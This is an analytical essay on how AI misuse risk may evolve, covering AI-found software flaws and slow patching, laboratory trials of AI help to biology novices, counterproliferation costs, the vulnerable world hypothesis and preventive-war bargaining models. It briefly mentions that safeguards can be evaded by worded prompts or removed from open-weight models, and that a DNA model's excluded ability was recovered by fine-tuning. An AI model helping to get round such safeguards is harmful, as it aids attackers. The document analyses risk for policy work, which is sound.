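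Such a filter can fail. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can get around many safeguards with carefully worded prompts, and that small teams can cheaply remove them from a model whose parameters they have. The assumption that AI obeys its controllers helps only with the first problem. A company's obedient model may refuse a criminal because the company told it to, but criminals who have their own copy control it themselves.

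### One flaw from discovery to installation

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It also built an exploit, a working attack, that would have let someone forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine and run, for example, a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The flaw now has a patch. Anthropic's description of its process shows how much work it takes, after finding such a flaw, to protect people from it.

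First, Anthropic's staff or an outside security firm reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. They then write a detailed report for the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. Maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are often volunteers. The maintainers design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. They then publish the patch, usually with a public warning.

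A published patch protects nobody until people install it. A company that uses wolfSSL in a product has to put the new version into that product and send the update to customers. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that administrators cannot install every patch immediately because they have to test it for conflicts with their other systems and keep those systems running in the meantime. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

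AI saves the most time in the first steps, finding the flaw and writing the exploit. It can also write patches, but people need to check them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. AI has so far done least to speed up the last steps, which depend on other people's schedules, old equipment and the cost of downtime.

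Delays in installing patches matter more as AI improves. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. But the patch itself gives attackers a clue about the flaw. If AI cuts the time needed to turn that clue into an exploit from weeks to hours, everyone who has not yet updated is in more danger.

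### How many flaws defenders have fixed

By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as rated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

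Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. The first reason should have faded over the summer as the early reports passed 90 days. But in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity found very little progress on Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws:

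| Anthropic's open-source ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The total grew by almost 12,000 in two months, while the number of fixes grew by 15. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the project's findings underwhelming. He notes that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Of the other 15, six described minor flaws and nine had not yet been assessed.

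The ledger probably understates fixes, because Anthropic updates it only occasionally and does not hear about every patch. Many of the entries made public by November were also new. Even so, only about 7% of the public entries had a recorded fix in September. In the simplified calculation above, a share that low would mean better searching favours attackers.

More than 1,600 of the public entries are duplicates. Garrity had warned that the longer a flaw sits in the queue, the more likely someone else is to find it. That can help if the other person fixes the flaw, but it also suggests that attackers could find the same flaws, so defenders cannot count on a flaw staying secret while they work through the backlog.

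Companies that fix their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that used one of Anthropic's publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own software and did not have to go through volunteer maintainers.

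The largest figures come from a survey of Glasswing partners, who reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans added about 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) gives the number of patches so far as more than 9,300, or roughly one for every 14 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the survey rests on only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

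These figures show that defenders with early access can find flaws on a huge scale, and that some can also repair their code quickly. But attackers can target the organisations that are slowest to update.

### Do attackers adopt AI faster?

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, supports premise 3. It makes no formal findings, but its experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can use AI to search for targets, find flaws and deceive employees in fewer steps and less time. AI does less to speed up defenders' work, which includes monitoring systems, confirming that alerts are real, coordinating several teams and installing patches without breaking anything. Defenders also have to protect every system at all times, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

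*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) rated AI's effect on each step of attack and defence on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstration in research papers, early real-world use and large-scale use. It concluded that AI had influenced attacks more than defence. Defenders already used AI to detect threats, but had not widely used it to decide which flaws mattered most or to repair them.

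But Guo and colleagues also found that most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research, while AI-driven attacks on people, such as phishing messages and faked voices, were already happening on a large scale. Their review predates Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to what attackers can do to software now. It does suggest that attackers adopt AI quickly where it is easy to use and requires no new skills.

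The difference in speed may be greatest at organisations with small security budgets. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities that hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have underinvested in security for years. Many have avoided serious harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI would remove that protection by letting attackers try thousands of minor targets.

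Besides access to a powerful model, these organisations need staff who can supervise it and connect it to old equipment without interrupting services. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such a small and varied market. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to identify the most important defenders, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time but needs a vaccine to follow it. Restricted access could also concentrate power, because it divides organisations into those with advanced AI and those without.

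Premise 3 is therefore probably true on average but false for some defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview before any criminal had open access to it, but a small hospital running ten-year-old software may be years behind both Mozilla and the criminals.

### Whether defenders win in the long run

Barak argues that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, he traces insecure software to economic causes that AI could remove. Companies prefer to pay programmers to add features, because features bring in money and victims bear much of the cost of security flaws. If writing code becomes almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and security. AI agents could also install patches and watch for intruders around the clock at organisations that cannot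 afford security staff today.

Barak gives the example of TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who stopped adding features in 1990 and has since only fixed bugs. The program is now nearly free of them, so it comes close to having the fixed stock of flaws that the simplified calculation assumes. In the longer term, Barak hopes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, will become possible even for large and complex software. He accepts that there may be novel attacks in the short run, because attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. His view is thus close to premises 3 and 4 combined.

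The National Academies also expect that AI could give defenders a lasting advantage if organisations invest enough. Unlike attackers, defenders can see their own networks in full. An AI system that continuously searches, repairs and monitors a network becomes more useful the more of the network it can see.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives three reasons why AI might favour attackers instead. The first is that inference, or running a trained model, is becoming more expensive. Older automated security tools were cheap to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. The most capable AI systems need much more computing power, especially when they work on a problem for a long time. Suppose a thorough check of one program costs $10,000 and a company uses 2,000 programs. The company would have to spend $20 million to check them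 all, while an attacker could spend $10,000 to check just one.

This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. If one team checks the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the resulting patches benefits. The argument is stronger for code and settings that only one organisation uses, because nobody else will share the cost of checking them. Subsidies such as Anthropic's usage credits could help only the organisations that receive them.

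High inference costs would also limit the attackers who matter most for misuse. Criminals and small groups have less money than states, so they would mostly use older capabilities that had become cheap, and by then defenders could afford them too. Withers writes that rising costs may benefit well-resourced attackers, so his argument gives more reason to fear cyberattacks by states than a lasting advantage for small groups. Barak similarly argues that if intelligence depends on computing power, and law-abiding people and institutions have far more of it than criminals do, they could use that advantage to shift many contests in favour of defence.

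His second reason, which also concerns states, is that AI able to carry out whole attacks without human help could support an invasion and leave people less time to calm a crisis. The third is that AI is unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers because defenders cannot tolerate mistakes on systems that people depend on. Obedient AI would reduce this problem. Defenders would have less reason to fear that it would ignore their instructions, and could let it do more of the slow work of installing and testing patches.

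Premise 4 looks more likely than not to hold for cybersecurity, at least against small groups. How soon it will hold is much less clear. That depends on how quickly hospitals, utilities and volunteer maintainers can repair their systems, and they have made the least progress so far.

### Measured harm

So far there is more evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done. By November 2026 Garrity had counted 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that he could attribute to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them (0.45%), one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file-sharing program. He takes this as evidence against the fear that Mythos would bring a new era of attacks.

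That figure is weak evidence either way. It covers only detected attacks on flaws that Anthropic's models or researchers found. The number may be low because early warning helped defenders fix many of these flaws before anyone could exploit them. It also doesn't measure what attackers find with their own AI tools. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Google has confirmed the first case in which real attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a flaw previously unknown to the software's makers.

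There are more signs of harm from deception. Guo and colleagues cite studies that found a 135% increase in social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or money) and a 260% increase in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT. AI may not have caused all of either increase. AI also prevents some fraud. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account.

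Total losses from cybercrime are hard to measure. Anthropic suggests about $500 billion a year, while Withers puts the figure above $1 trillion if it includes indirect costs such as security spending. Both estimates cover all cybercrime, with or without AI, so they cannot show whether AI has started to raise the total.

All of this is also far from a catastrophe. NotPetya, a cyberattack by the Russian state that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, caused over $10 billion in damage, about a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Withers thinks one reason was a shortage of skilled labour, because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI could remove that limit for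 small groups as well as for armies.

The evidence from cybersecurity thus supports a period of greater exposure from 2026 until repairs catch up. It does not yet show that cyberattacks by small groups are more likely than war between great powers to cause a catastrophe, as the first proposition requires. Misuse would rank first in the early phase only if small groups carried out a far more destructive cyberattack than any so far, or if most of the danger came from biological weapons.

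## Where defences may not catch up

Once someone has written a software patch, every user can download it at almost no cost. Getting people to install it may take months, as the cyber evidence shows, but nobody has to manufacture it. Protection against disease consists mostly of physical goods. Factories have to make every vaccine dose, mask and air filter, someone has to pay for them, and nurses or builders have to deliver or install them.

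The danger of misuse declines after an early peak only if defenders eventually catch up. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any cyberattack has so far. If biological defences lagged for decades, the total danger of misuse might therefore hardly fall, even if software became secure.

### Vaccines, filters and screening

AI can already speed up vaccine design. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge vaccine meant to work against many coronaviruses at once. It is the first vaccine designed completely with AI to reach a human trial, where it appeared safe in healthy volunteers and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. AI does much less to speed up the larger trials still needed to show that the vaccine prevents illness, or the mass production that would follow.

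Official procedures add further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice.

Air filters and good masks have an advantage over vaccines because they remove particles from the air regardless of which pathogen the particles carry. A government could put them in place before anyone knew what the next threat would be, and they would still work against the one after that. But they are hard to fund in years without a pandemic, when they seem to achieve nothing.

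Screening acts earlier, when an attacker tries to obtain materials. Building a virus from a digital sequence requires physical DNA, which many laboratories order from companies. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point but say it is weakening, because AI can design sequences that do the same job as a known hazard without resembling it, and because benchtop machines increasingly let laboratories make their own DNA.

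Governments have begun to act. In 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

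Restricting AI models is unlikely to be enough. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest amount of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey of AI tools for biology in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

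Attackers face physical obstacles too. A criminal needs only a computer to run a hacking tool, but someone making a pathogen needs equipment, materials and hands-on skill. If AI cannot supply that skill, biological misuse may stay rare even if defences are weak.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned half to use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous questions.

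Apart from safety training, the participants received no laboratory instruction and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks. Three of these made up a "core sequence" that resembles building a virus from its genetic code: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

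So few people finished that Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it. They put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 85.5%. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

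The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A real attack would also be harder than the trial. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they carried out the steps as separate exercises. Succeeding at all of them would not prove that someone could complete a whole project alone.

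### What the trial cannot show about 2026 models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The models were from 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better models could change the result. It is based on the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task, but only 12 of them (21%) completed it, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

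However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work may have been as high as 41%. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

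Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift, which is the improvement in what people can do with AI.

Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest substitute is a study in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, by asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The study is weak evidence that these models are safe, because it had few participants, one of them a significant outlier, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection is in the early stages of running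 laboratory trials for more capable models.

Other evidence suggests greater uplift, at least on written and computer-based tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. That study also used 2025 models, so its result differs from the laboratory trial's more because of the kind of work than the age of the models.

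People may fail to get the best out of a model. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the models arose because the models tested alone were newer. But novices may also ask the wrong questions or fail to recognise a bad answer, and an AI that managed more of the project itself would depend less on their judgement.

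Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 of them and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials, so the system was far from independent. A company that owns such a laboratory can also check what its customers are making. But if a machine can supply the skills that novices lacked in 2025, the need for those skills is a less dependable barrier.

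A large effect in the laboratory does not necessarily raise the risk of an outbreak by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. An attacker still has to obtain materials and avoid the police, and AI may help less with those steps.

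### When control becomes too expensive

Governments could try to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from people they do not trust. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), offers a framework for judging how long that can work. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having. A control regime tolerates access for some of them and has to stop the rest. As the number it has to stop grows, the cost of enforcement rises and may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain, so controls can fail even if no government relaxes them.

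A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this could happen. Suppose that ten trusted actors want a capability today, and that the number of actors who want it doubles every year as its price halves. Monitoring each additional actor costs $1 million a year, and the regime can spend $200 million a year.

| Invented example | Actors who want the capability | Actors to monitor | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
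| Today | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| Year 2 | 40 | 30 | $30 million |
| Year 4 | 160 | 150 | $150 million |
| Year 5 | 320 | 310 | $310 million |

The regime can afford its task in year 4 but not in year 5. Export controls that doubled the price would delay the failure by only one year. A cheaper way of monitoring many actors would help much more. If the total cost rose by $20 million each time the number of actors doubled, instead of by $1 million with each actor, the same budget would last ten years.

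Sytsma similarly concludes that raising the cost of acquisition gives defenders a limited period, which governments can extend by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. Like Toner, he recommends using that time to build defences, but he also wants to control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability. In biology these include synthetic DNA, which may still be controllable after the models have spread everywhere.

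The framework counts everyone who wants a capability, which is a poor guide to how many people want to commit mass murder. Most users of a powerful biology model would be students, doctors and drug companies. Monitoring them all might become unaffordable even if the number of dangerous people hardly changed. Enforcement could then fail without a catastrophe, though the few dangerous users would be harder to find.

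### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Sytsma's framework assumes that a capability gets cheaper gradually. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if some future technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

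Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But in the 1930s nobody could be sure that a bomb would be so hard to make. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Governments might have banned research in nuclear physics, but students would have wondered why and eventually worked it out. Confiscating all glass and batteries would have been nearly impossible. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, and that even the optimistic outcome would have involved strict surveillance and severe punishments.

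In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom sets out the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

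Bostrom considers four general remedies, including limits on technological development. Giving up technology altogether would be unrealistic and disastrous, but people could delay the most dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. This helps less if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon it guards against.

Changing people's motives looks even less promising against small groups. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy civilisation if they could. Halving that group would prevent catastrophe only if a future technology required more than 4,000 attackers. Nobody knows how many it would require, but if the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on, halving the group would remove about 8% of the danger. This is within the 5% to 10% that Bostrom suggests.

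The other two remedies are preventive policing thorough enough to stop almost any attack and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To show how far policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers. He acknowledges but barely discusses the serious potential downsides of these remedies. For example, a ruler could use the same surveillance to entrench their power.

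In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. History gives his doubt some support, since civilisation has survived every invention so far and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. Bostrom attributes this to luck. The record fits either view, because surviving past inventions does not rule out a future one that could destroy civilisation.

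The hypothesis also does not predict when a black ball would appear, so it cannot establish that misuse will rank first in any particular phase. It does explain why defenders might never catch up. Bostrom points out that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, and otherwise could be permanent. He also expects some black-ball technologies to be difficult to use at first, which might give governments several years to respond. Obedient AI could shorten that period by guiding beginners through the difficult parts.

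### Three ways misuse could change over time

Misuse might peak once, peak again with each new technology, or rise steadily. The pattern depends on how often dangerous technologies arrive and how long defenders take to counter each one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new technology adds 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard from misuse until defenders counter it. If only one arrives and defenders counter it after four years, the hazard has one early peak. If one arrives every ten years and defenders counter each after four years, the hazard is 1% for four years in every ten. If one arrives every five years and defenders never counter any, the hazard reaches 5% after 20 years.

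MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect further peaks. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The possible dangers they list include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet thought of. Defences against one may be useless against the next, as vaccines would be against drones. Chan and colleagues add the distant possibility of "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade our immune systems.

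Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computational biology much more than drug development, which requires slow experiments. Official schedules and human decisions might hardly speed up. In the example with a new danger every ten years, if dangerous technologies arrived ten times as fast but defenders worked only twice as fast, defenders would be like the hospital that never catches up. From the second year, the hazard would stay at 2% instead of returning to zero between peaks.

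Acceleration could help defenders too. AI might design a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or find a much cheaper way to clean the air. General defences like these would do more to prevent later peaks than many separate responses, because they could work against a new pathogen on the day it appeared.

Repeatedly measuring what attackers can do and how well people are protected would help tell the three patterns apart better than counting attacks. Attack counts would be a poor guide because catastrophic attacks are rare, and a decade without one could be luck.

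| Pattern | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One early peak | Protection against known threats spreads, each new threat takes less time to counter, and general defences work against unfamiliar ones |
| A new peak with each technology | People become safer from each old threat, but exposure jumps whenever a new kind of weapon appears |
| A steady rise | Old methods of attack still work years later, while new ones keep arriving and novices succeed more often |

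Researchers could, for example, repeat the laboratory trial every year with the latest models and the same tasks. If more novices succeeded each time, that would show that attackers were gaining ability, but it would fit the early years of any of the three patterns. Someone would also have to measure how many DNA suppliers screen their orders, how many buildings have good filters and how long a new vaccine takes to reach most people.

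Current evidence best supports repeated peaks in risk. Software defences improve once people install them, and nothing suggests that physical protection is impossible. But vaccines and screening still respond mainly to known threats, while AI makes it easier to create unfamiliar ones. Risk would rise steadily only if defenders failed against one technology after another, and there is less evidence for that.

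If the danger of misuse persisted, it would weaken the last part of the sequence claim more than the middle. In the earlier invented example, the risk from misuse falls from 1.0% a year to 0.1% by the late phase. If it stayed at 1.0%, war would still overtake it in the middle phase at 2.0%, but entrenchment would not rank first in the late phase at 0.5%.

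## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

Even if misuse stayed dangerous for decades, war could become a greater risk for a time. The sequence claim predicts this for the middle phase, mainly because of preventive war, an attack by a state that expects to be weaker later. But war harms both sides, and a rising state would rather make concessions than be attacked, so an explanation of preventive war has to show why the two states cannot strike a deal.

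### Why a bargain can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treats as the central puzzle about war why states fight even though fighting destroys things both sides value. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 10. Each has a 0.5 probability of winning all of it in a war, and the war would destroy things worth 1 to each of them. Fighting is then worth 4 to each state (0.5 × 10 − 1), so both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 4, such as an even split.

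The same holds for other odds. If state A would win with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer a peaceful split that gives A between *p* − c_A and *p* + c_B. Such a range exists unless the states enjoy taking risks. Hostility, greed and the absence of a world government are therefore not enough to explain a war.

Fearon finds two main obstacles to a deal. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate them. If each state in the example thought it had a 0.7 probability of winning, each would expect 6 from a war, and no division of 10 gives both of them 6. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct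 Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger. This can happen even if the two states understand each other perfectly, because they have no court or police force that could hold the stronger one to its word.

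Fearon allowed a third possible cause of war, that some prizes cannot be divided. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is really a commitment problem too. If a war would give state A the prize with probability 0.6, the states could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

Powell also points out that private information explains some wars poorly. If it were the only obstacle to peace, states would settle once they learned the truth about each other. Yet in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Better intelligence about a rival's AI project might likewise make war more likely if it confirmed a government's worst fears.

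### A simplified model of a rapid shift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share benefits worth 10, 1 now and 9 later. The declining state would have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is developing a technology that will soon cut that chance to 5%. Whoever wins a war takes all the benefits from then on.

War now is worth 5 to the declining state, minus the cost of fighting. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer it all of today's benefit, which is 1. Later, the rising state will be able to take nearly everything. If the declining state's share then matches its chance of winning a war, it will get 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45 to the declining state, so it fights if war would cost it less than 3.55.

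Both states would prefer a permanent even split to war. But once the rising state is strong, it will have no reason to keep to the split, and the declining state will have no way to force it to. Even a government that sincerely promises to keep to the split cannot bind its successors. The rising state also cannot make up for this by giving the declining state enough in advance, because the total benefit available today is only 1.

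Any change that makes the later share larger, or more secure, weakens the incentive to attack:

| Change to the example | Most that peace can give | Declining state fights if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| Its later chance of winning falls only to 0.4 | 4.60 | 0.40 |
| It has a reliable guarantee of 30% of later benefits | 3.70 | 1.30 |
| It has a reliable guarantee of 45% of later benefits | 5.05 | It never fights |

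A costlier war also removes the incentive. With the original odds, the declining state would keep the peace if war cost it 4.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the benefits arrive in ten yearly instalments of 1, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year, from 50% in the first year to 5% in the tenth. The total decline is the same as before. If the declining state fights at once, it expects 5 minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can collect up to 1 this year and then fight with a 45% chance of winning the remaining 9, for an expected total of 5.05 minus the same cost. Waiting is also better in every later year, so it never attacks, however small the cost of war. To prevent an attack, the rising state has to hand over almost all of the first year's benefit, but that benefit is large enough, and the amount it has to hand over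 shrinks as its rival weakens.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the "bargaining surplus", which is the total value to be shared minus what each side could secure by fighting. If the shift is slow, the rising state can keep the peace by making concessions over time.

### How destructive the war can be

Fearon's own model has benefits that arrive in every period for ever. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. The rising state's chance of winning goes up from p₁ to p₂, and the declining state attacks if

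$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where c_B is what the war costs it. When leaders care a great deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes, because a single cost looks small beside endless benefits. Even a modest shift can then justify a war.

That is a poor description of nuclear war, which might damage a country for generations. Powell instead supposes that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of all the benefits. If Δ is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, and both states care about the future enough, war is sure to follow when

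$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

By this formula, a war that would destroy 10% of what is at stake requires a shift of more than 11 percentage points. If it would destroy 30%, the shift has to exceed 43 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

The formula is much less likely than Fearon's to predict war, partly because it assumes that the declining state receives what its rival would save by avoiding a later war. The simplified example left out those savings, and in that example the declining state would accept a war that destroyed up to 71% of all the benefits. If it could count on receiving all of its rival's savings, it would fight only if the war destroyed less than about 26%. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much a dominant state would give up to avoid a war it was almost certain to win, and pessimistic leaders would expect it to give up very little.

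### Preventive wars before AI

A declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. According to Fearon, it attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. So even if a state that led in AI sincerely promised never to invade anyone, its rivals would still have a motive to attack it, because they would expect to lose later disputes over trade, borders and influence.

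In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise of restraint was not worth proposing because it plainly could not have been enforced. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

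Powell also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. None of those wars involved nuclear weapons, so a closer precedent for AI is the early 1950s, when the United States knew that the Soviet Union would soon have a large nuclear force. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and asked whether it had a duty to fight at the best moment. The United States never launched that war, although it expected to lose its nuclear superiority.

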